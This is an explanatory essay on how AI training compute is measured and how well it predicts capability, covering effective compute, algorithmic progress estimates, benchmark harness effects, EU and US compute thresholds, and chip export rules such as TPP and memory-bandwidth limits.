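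Test scores rise with training compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and MATH Level 5, a set of hard maths problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10^24 operations did little better than guessing. Above that, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5 the rise was about 17 points, with much more scatter. At 12 points per tenfold increase, the 17 per cent gap between the two counts for Llama 3.1 405B corresponds to less than one point on GPQA Diamond. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 did better than older ones on both tests, so compute was not the only factor.

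Meta's Llama 3 family allows a comparison in which methods changed less. Meta released eight text-only models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The comparison isn't perfect, because Meta used its largest model to improve the smaller ones. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used these models to estimate how scores rise with pre-training compute, then predicted the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted, or slightly better.

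A single test covers only a narrow range of ability, since weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. They assumed that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))),

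and looked for the capability of each model and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark that best fit the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts 38 per cent for GPT-4 and 64 per cent for GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Several of Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A single compute total for each model could not predict these differences between benchmarks, however compute was measured.

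Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also reports that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. The effects of the two are hard to separate because newer models have usually been trained with more compute. The correlation between compute and capability across all models therefore partly reflects better methods.

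### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to count the better methods separately. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, gives the usual definition:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute older methods would have needed to reach the same capability. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. From this gap, Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. The two models came out about five years apart, so the total gain is between 2^5 and 5^5, or 32 and 3,125. By this measure, gpt-oss-20b has the effective compute of that many GPT-3 training runs.

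### How fast the efficiency gain grows

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress, the yearly growth of the efficiency gain, in two main ways. One is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a trend line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fits such a statistical model to 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly older networks such as LSTMs. It finds that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. One weakness is that it assumes every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. A researcher who worked on the original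 estimate, writing in the Epoch AI essay, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho and Denain's 2025 study found faster progress than earlier work did, but its results were broadly consistent with that work.

The highest estimates come from more recent models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. It covers 2023 to 2025, includes methods applied after pre-training, and fits a trend line for each of several capability levels, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and a published index of test scores. The median line gives a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Part of the fall may come from developers tuning newer models to the tests, and part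 from reasoning models, which use more compute when they answer. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

An Epoch AI essay found that published estimates of efficiency gains in pre-training ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Its best guess for all kinds of training is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The table applies some of these rates to a training run of 10^25 operations, compared with the methods of two years earlier.

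| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1 × 10^27 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 3.6 × 10^28 |

The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, even though everyone agrees on the number of operations. Some of this spread reflects real differences, because the estimates cover different periods and kinds of training. Even so, the threefold error in counting operations discussed earlier is small compared with this spread.

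### Gains that grow with scale

The higher estimates of yearly efficiency gains are hard to reconcile with what developers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress each year would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient. But both models are transformers, and their designs have a lot in common. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better data, or that some new methods save a larger share of the compute in larger runs.

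Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the idea that savings grow with scale. They started with a small modern transformer and replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler version. The parts included the activation function, the way the model marks each token's position, the step that keeps numbers within a suitable range, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, would give a 21.7-fold saving. The measured saving from the combined improvements was only 7.9-fold, so some of them overlap.

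The team then trained models of different sizes, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Transformers with old parts and transformers with new parts improved at almost the same rate as compute grew. LSTMs improved more slowly, so they fell further behind. An LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times to reach a lower one.

The formula for a scaling law explains why. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is A/C^a for the old design and B/C^b for the new one, where C is training compute. To match a new model trained with C operations, the old design needs C′ operations, where A/C′^a = B/C^b. This gives

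efficiency gain = C′/C = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1).

The gain is the same at every scale, and can be stated as a single multiplier, only when the two exponents are equal and C drops out. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute. With a = 0.07 and b = 0.09, for instance, it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extend their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as typical for 2023, and estimate that replacing LSTMs with transformers gives a 352-fold gain at that scale. Moving from Kaplan and colleagues' split between parameters and tokens to Hoffmann and colleagues' split gives another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 operations,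 the total gain might be only 20-fold.

The yearly rate of efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year because the gap widens with scale, while the gain over dense transformers stays at about twofold.

The evidence for these exact numbers is thin. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them, and a small error in an exponent would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and the team ran no experiments on training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with only about a fifth of all progress, whereas Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 72 per cent. The general pattern has more support, since Epoch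 AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which describes a literature review and small experiments at the University of Chicago, also reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to show their benefits.

### Larsen's objections

Thomas Larsen, an AI policy researcher, argues that effective compute is too ambiguous to use unless people name a test, a scale and a starting date. The test matters because some methods improve one result and not another. Having a model write out its reasoning can greatly improve its answers to maths problems without improving its text prediction. Effective compute based on a maths test could therefore rise a lot while effective compute based on loss, the model's error in predicting text, stayed the same.

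If LSTMs stopped improving beyond a certain size, an LSTM might need a million times the compute to match a slightly better transformer. The transformer would then count as a millionfold gain in compute efficiency, even though few users would notice the difference.

Larsen found these gaps in AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without better training techniques, but did not specify the baseline techniques or the scale at which to compare them. OpenAI promised to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled, but did not define the term. Larsen would base such rules on simple test scores instead, so that a developer runs its more thorough safety tests after every 5 per cent improvement on a cheap benchmark.

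A reader asked Larsen why people don't use the actual number of operations, which is at least a matter of fact. He answered that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same count can differ widely in capability.

A stronger reply is that effective compute can correct for choices that distort the raw count. A model a third of Chinchilla's size, trained on nine times as many tokens, would take three times as many operations and perform about equally well. The raw count would make it look like a much bigger advance than it is, whereas effective compute, which is calculated from performance, would be the same for both. But developers can't calculate effective compute until the model exists, so regulators couldn't use it before training, whereas they can use a count of operations then. Larsen adds that a developer could lower a model's effective compute by making it do badly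 on the test.

### Capability from outside pre-training

Raw counts and effective compute both predicted capability better when pre-training took up nearly all the operations. Policy writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI put its share at 90 to 99 per cent when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since found several ways to improve a model with operations that each add much more capability than the average one, or that a count leaves out.

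Reinforcement learning is the clearest example. OpenAI's o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 95 per cent on MATH Level 5, while GPT-4o scored 48 and 50 per cent. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI has confirmed neither. By Denain's trend, 10 per cent more pre-training would have added about half a point on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek has published a similar result for R1-Zero, which went from 10 to 71 per cent on a maths competition after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

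In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. A count of the student's operations leaves out the operations used to train the teacher and produce its outputs. Adding the teacher's whole training run would also be misleading if the teacher had several students or was itself a product.

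Training totals can also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Microsoft trained its phi-4 model partly on text written by GPT-4o, and generating such text accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Developers also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the usual totals omit the compute these models use. Epoch AI's estimates add pre-training and post-training compute with equal weight and leave out synthetic data generation.

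Counting all operations equally mattered less when post-training used very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and Reflection AI has already used more chip time on reinforcement learning for Beam than on pre-training it. As post-training grows, each extra operation will probably add less capability, so a conversion rate taken from o1 could soon be out of date.

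### Exchanging training for inference

A reasoning model uses more operations after training, because it writes many more tokens for each answer. The best available estimate, from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), is that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

That figure combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers, so it isn't a pure exchange rate between training and inference. Epoch AI also warns that it comes from limited data and varies between tests, as the o1 results show. If pre-training adds 12 points on GPQA Diamond per tenfold increase in compute, o1's 29-point lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to using about 260 times the compute. The same calculation gives about 440 times on MATH Level 5. These trends don't hold exactly over such a range, but the gain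 for hard science and maths looks much larger than tenfold.

Whether the exchange saves operations overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose an ordinary model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A reasoning model matches it with a tenth of that total, split between 32 billion parameters and 630 billion tokens. If the ordinary model writes 500 tokens per answer and the reasoning model writes 5,000, then at two operations per parameter per token:

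- ordinary model: 1.0 × 10^14 operations per answer
- reasoning model: 3.2 × 10^14 operations per answer

The reasoning model takes 1.1 × 10^24 fewer operations to train, but its longer answers use up that saving after about 5 billion responses. Measured in chip time, the saving would probably run out sooner, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training models.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

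OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case of a better model with a smaller training total. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but in September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. GPT-5 still scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and Denain's capability scale, a gap equal to about a year of progress by the leading models.

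In a rough illustration from Epoch AI, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on newer post-training methods and get the same overall performance as from $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training methods. Applying the newer methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

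The case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI published neither total and Epoch AI compared only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks that once experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5, the better model, since projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-4.5 gained about as much from its extra pre-training as the Llama trend predicted, so the link between compute and capability still held. Training compute did not correctly rank GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 because OpenAI changed its post-training methods between the two models. That change was part of a wider shift toward reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

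### Using loss instead of operations

Some researchers would predict capability from pre-training loss instead of compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that transformers with the same pre-training loss perform similarly on other tests, even when they differ in size and amount of data. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which an operation count does not.

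In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. He gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. At those losses, the models typically give the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. OpenAI measures these losses on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so they can't be compared with the losses quoted earlier for web text.

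The same figures show how much models improve after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. He attributes OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. Pachocki accepts that reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss.

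Comparisons between companies are also difficult because they use different tokenisers and data. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model, at 0.819, directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokeniser and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Larsen, in *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome a limit based on loss despite thinking developers could game it. Loss is probably a better guide than operation counts to how good a pre-trained model is, but neither accounts for what a developer does with the model next.

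### One model, two scores

A model's score can change a great deal with no further training. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A model plays through a harness, which is software that presents each game and controls what the model can see from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

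ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The table gives the score and the cost of the whole test at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
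|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

These results don't show capability rising steadily with inference compute. With the Standard harness, the best score also cost the least, perhaps because a model that understands a game wastes fewer turns on it. The model also did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score.

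OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut output tokens to a sixth.

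Mixing harnesses can make progress look faster than it was. Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the second score came from the Standard harness. The news site TNW made the same comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies and the other harness to measure what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Either is reasonable, but a plot of scores against training compute has to use the same one throughout.

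### Missing totals for closed models

It is hard to check how well compute predicts the capability of the newest models, because developers of closed models, which outsiders can't download, often keep their training totals secret. OpenAI's essay on perplexity gives its models' losses but not the number of operations used to train them. Researchers have to guess the totals for models such as GPT-5 and o1. If they infer a model's compute partly from how capable it seems, the correlation between compute and capability will look stronger than it is.

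Missing compute figures can also bias comparisons between groups of models. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noticed that the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, seemed to need about a tenth of the training compute of the best closed ones. Someone replied that this was mainly because compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The few closed models with known totals also tend to be large, so the apparent tenfold advantage may have little to do with training efficiency.

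## What laws and export rules count

Some governments require AI developers to calculate the total number of operations used in training, whether or not they publish it. The US government also restricts exports of AI chips based on their speed and, more recently, their memory. Each of these rules relies on more than one number.

### Limits on training totals

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold. Developers had to notify the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, so even this early rule didn't treat all operations alike.

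The EU's AI Act sets its general threshold at a tenth of the order's. Article 51, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, is above the EU threshold but would have been below the general US one.

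| Rule | Training total | What else matters | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Lower limit for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 floating-point operations | The European Commission can add models below the limit | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
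| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Commission enforces those rules and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

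California counts the operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

The revenue test narrows California's law, because a start-up that passes 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties. A company with $10 billion in revenue is exempt if its models stay below 10^26, however capable they are. The EU, by contrast, can designate a model below its limit based on other evidence of the model's capabilities or impact.

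### How the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what compute developers should count. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The guidelines also use a lower limit, 10^23 operations, to help identify "general-purpose" models, whose providers have lighter duties such as documentation. The Commission chose this number after looking at eight models with roughly a billion parameters, whose totals ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. A model with 600 million parameters was above the limit, at 1.3 × 10^23, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while one with 3.8 billion parameters was below it because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion.

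A model trained with more than 10^23 operations counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or make images or video from text, and can also do a wide range of tasks well. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

Developers can count from the model or from the hardware, as described at the start, or use another method. They must document their assumptions and believe that the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 and 4.4 × 10^25, would therefore be acceptable. The tolerance matters more near the limit, where a developer could report 9.7 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.25 × 10^25.

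The Commission accepts the 6ND formula for "large" dense transformers, for which the operations that compare tokens in attention should be negligible. A footnote counts a model as large if it has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. This seems to be a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites, compare the length of the text with the model's width, not its number of parameters. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the footnote requires many more than about 11,000 parameters. Llama 3.1 405B meets that test with 405 billion, although comparing tokens at that length would add about two thirds to its operations.

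### Synthetic data and other work before release

For the 10^25 limit, developers should count all the operations that contribute to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. They should also count the operations used to generate data that they throw away. If they combine existing models into a new one, they have to include the operations used to train the originals.

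Developers don't have to count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the finished model
- research that helps only by teaching people something
- training the teacher model in distillation
- training reward models
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

These choices can decide whether a model is above or below the limit. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters, itself trained on 15 trillion tokens, writes 10 trillion tokens of private text. The developer uses this text to train a model with 30 billion parameters:

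- training the small model: 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24
- writing the text: 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion = 8 × 10^24
- training the large model: 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25

The Commission would leave out the large model's training, so the small model's total is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the limit. If the large model had written 20 trillion tokens and the developer had discarded half, the total would be 1.8 × 10^25. On a plain reading of the guidelines, the developer could then reduce it to 1.8 × 10^24 by publishing the text, without changing the model. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

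The count for the 10^23 limit is narrower. It covers only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, so the same small model's total would be 1.8 × 10^24 operations, whether or not the text was public.

The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. This suits a rule about capability, at least for 8-bit training, since DeepSeek's results suggest that an 8-bit operation contributes nearly as much to a model as a 16-bit one. It is less clear whether integer operations count. The guidelines refer to "all operations", but the Act mentions only floating-point ones, so Hooker's loophole may still exist. The US order and California's law avoid it by naming both integer and floating-point operations.

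A developer must estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue, for example with test results or forecasts, that the model is less capable than its total suggests. Safety measures aren't grounds for an exemption. The developer's duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

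### Three problems with training totals

Policy writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give three reasons why training totals are becoming a worse guide to capability. One is that some operations improve a model much more than others. They cite the large gains OpenAI's o1 seems to have made from a small amount of reasoning training. If post-training remains this efficient, a future model could stay well below a limit and still be more capable than the models the limit was meant to catch.

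Developers also use compute in ways that the usual totals miss. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a larger teacher model, Behemoth. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a "universal verifier" and reward models. Kimi K2's developers used models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The EU's rules cover some of this work because they include private synthetic data, but the Commission deliberately leaves out the operations used to train teacher models and reward models.

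The remaining problem is that a count of training operations can't include tools that people add later, and better tools let a model do more. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes the company's Claude model a much better programming assistant by connecting it to outside tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 also scored higher with tools than without them.

Epoch AI and its co-writers don't want to abandon compute limits altogether, partly because they expect the companies that use the most compute to keep producing the most capable models. They suggest better measures of compute, more thorough testing, and rules aimed at whole organisations or particular uses of AI.

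Defenders of compute limits agree with much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a limit as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny and needs regular updating. The AI Act provides for both, since developers can present test results and Article 51 requires the Commission to change the limit when necessary.

Epoch AI and its co-writers reply that changing the compute limit would be enough if only pre-training methods were improving. It probably won't be enough while developers keep finding new kinds of training, because nobody knows how much each kind contributes. This is a good reason to rely more on tests, but it doesn't show that dropping the compute limit would help regulators choose which models to test.

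### Which way should the limit move?

Updating the limit is hard because there are good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a limit meant to catch a fixed level of capability should fall 16-fold in three years, from 10^25 to about 6 × 10^23.

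But if the totals of the most advanced models keep growing fourfold a year, a limit meant to cover only those models should rise 64-fold in three years, to 6.4 × 10^26. The two answers differ by a factor of about a thousand. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says it doesn't consider this level fixed. That favours raising the limit, though doing so would leave models as dangerous as those of 2023 outside the presumption.

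France and Germany have pushed for a higher limit to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the regulatory news service MLex. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a way for developers to challenge the classification.

*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note seen by MLex listed a review of the limit among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The Commission gave less priority to work on other criteria for systemic risk. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to updating the limit, although tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The power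 to update the limit only partly answers criticism of it if officials are slow to use that power.

### Measuring the speed of a chip

Rules about hardware have to measure speed, because an unused chip has no training total. Executive Order 14110 also covered computing clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. It didn't say how many bits each operation should use. About 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold with 16-bit numbers, but only about 50,000 would be needed with 8-bit numbers.

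US export rules avoid this ambiguity with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

For an H100, the two common formats give almost the same result:

- 16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference comes from rounding. The formula counts a multiply-add as two operations and ignores the doubled speeds that chip makers advertise for matrices with many zeros. If a chip's score varies by number format, the highest score counts. NVIDIA's Rubin, for example, scores about 64,000 with 16-bit numbers and 140,000 with 8-bit ones.

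### How NVIDIA designed chips to fit the rules

The US government first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on an early version of this measure and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The A100 scored 4,992, just above the first threshold. NVIDIA responded with chips that had slower links, including the H800, which kept the H100's peak speed for AI arithmetic.

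In October 2023 officials dropped the condition about links, so the H800 needed a licence. They also limited TPP relative to the area of the chip, to stop buyers from getting around the rule with many small chips. NVIDIA then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It could do only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a TPP of 2,368, but it had 96 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35 trillion.

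The H20 was a poor replacement for the H100 in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H20s would take 195 days to do 10^25 16-bit operations, compared with 29 days for 10,000 H100s. But the speed of generating text for a few users depends mainly on how fast the chip reads its memory. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, an H20 would take 17.5 milliseconds to produce a token for a single user, and an H100 would take 21. The H20 loses this advantage when serving many users, because its arithmetic units become the bottleneck at about 37 users, compared with about 295 for the H100.

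A limit on TPP therefore restricted training much more than inference. In December 2024 the government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, but the new rule didn't cover memory already built into a chip like the H20. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. A few months later, the government agreed to grant licences for the H20.

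### The 2026 rule for the H200

The next change made exports easier but kept a limit on memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) for exports from the United States to China and Macau. The Bureau used to presume that it would refuse licences for these exports, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

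The table compares five chips against these limits. The scores for the H200 and AMD's MI325X come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Limit | 21,000 | 6,500 |

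The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is roughly right for total processing performance (TPP), which is 6.7 times as high, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high. A Chinese company that wanted to serve a few users quickly would gain much less from switching to the H200 than one that wanted to train a model.

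*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the US think tank IAPS, explains that higher memory bandwidth helps developers train larger models and use mixture-of-experts designs. The bandwidth limit stops chip makers from repeating the H20's design with even faster memory. For example, a chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and the B200's memory would easily pass the TPP test but fail the bandwidth test.

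The Bureau defines memory bandwidth broadly to prevent another workaround. Exporters must count bandwidth to memory inside the chip's package as well as to separate memory chips. They can leave out memory the chip reaches over its links to other devices only if they include that traffic in a separate figure for the links.

An independent US laboratory must check each shipment before export, though it can test a sample of the chips. It confirms the TPP, the memory bandwidth, the speed of the links and the amount of memory. This policy limits only the first two, so a chip could still qualify with very fast links or a very large memory.

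The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* points out that this effectively excludes chips made only for China. This requirement probably works better against chips like the H20 than any formula, because a chip maker can't design a new product to fit just inside the limits.

For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau can be at most half the total TPP shipped to US customers. Identical chips have the same TPP, so this is equivalent to limiting the number of chips. IAPS warns that exports on this scale would still greatly improve China's capabilities.

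If the buyer plans to rent out the chips over the internet, the exporter must also give the Bureau the names of any intended customers in China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer trains a model on the exported chips, it can't give the model's parameters to anyone not named in the application unless the Bureau agrees.

### Why the two kinds of rule need different measures

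The Commission counts operations regardless of precision, while the Bureau multiplies by the number of bits. Each method is reasonable for its purpose. If the Commission weighted operations by bits, a developer could halve its legal total by training in 8 bits instead of 16, even though the model would be nearly as good. If the Bureau ignored precision, a chip's score would depend on which format the exporter chose.

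Memory bandwidth belongs in an export rule for chips because it affects what the buyer can do with the chip, but it would add nothing to a count of the operations used to train a model.

A limit on each chip also can't control how large a model somebody trains, because the buyer can use more chips or run them for longer. If US customers had bought a million H200s, exporters could apply to send 500,000 to China. At 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those 500,000 chips could together do 10^26 operations in about six days, although each is well within the Bureau's limits.

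## Whether chip time can be traded as a commodity

Two H200s have the same specifications, so an export rule can treat them as equal, but two customers may pay very different rents for them. Several exchanges want to offer futures contracts based on chip rents, so that people could trade chip time as a commodity. CME Group (2026), a large US exchange operator, announced its plan in May, and its chief executive, Terry Duffy, called compute "the new oil of the 21st century".

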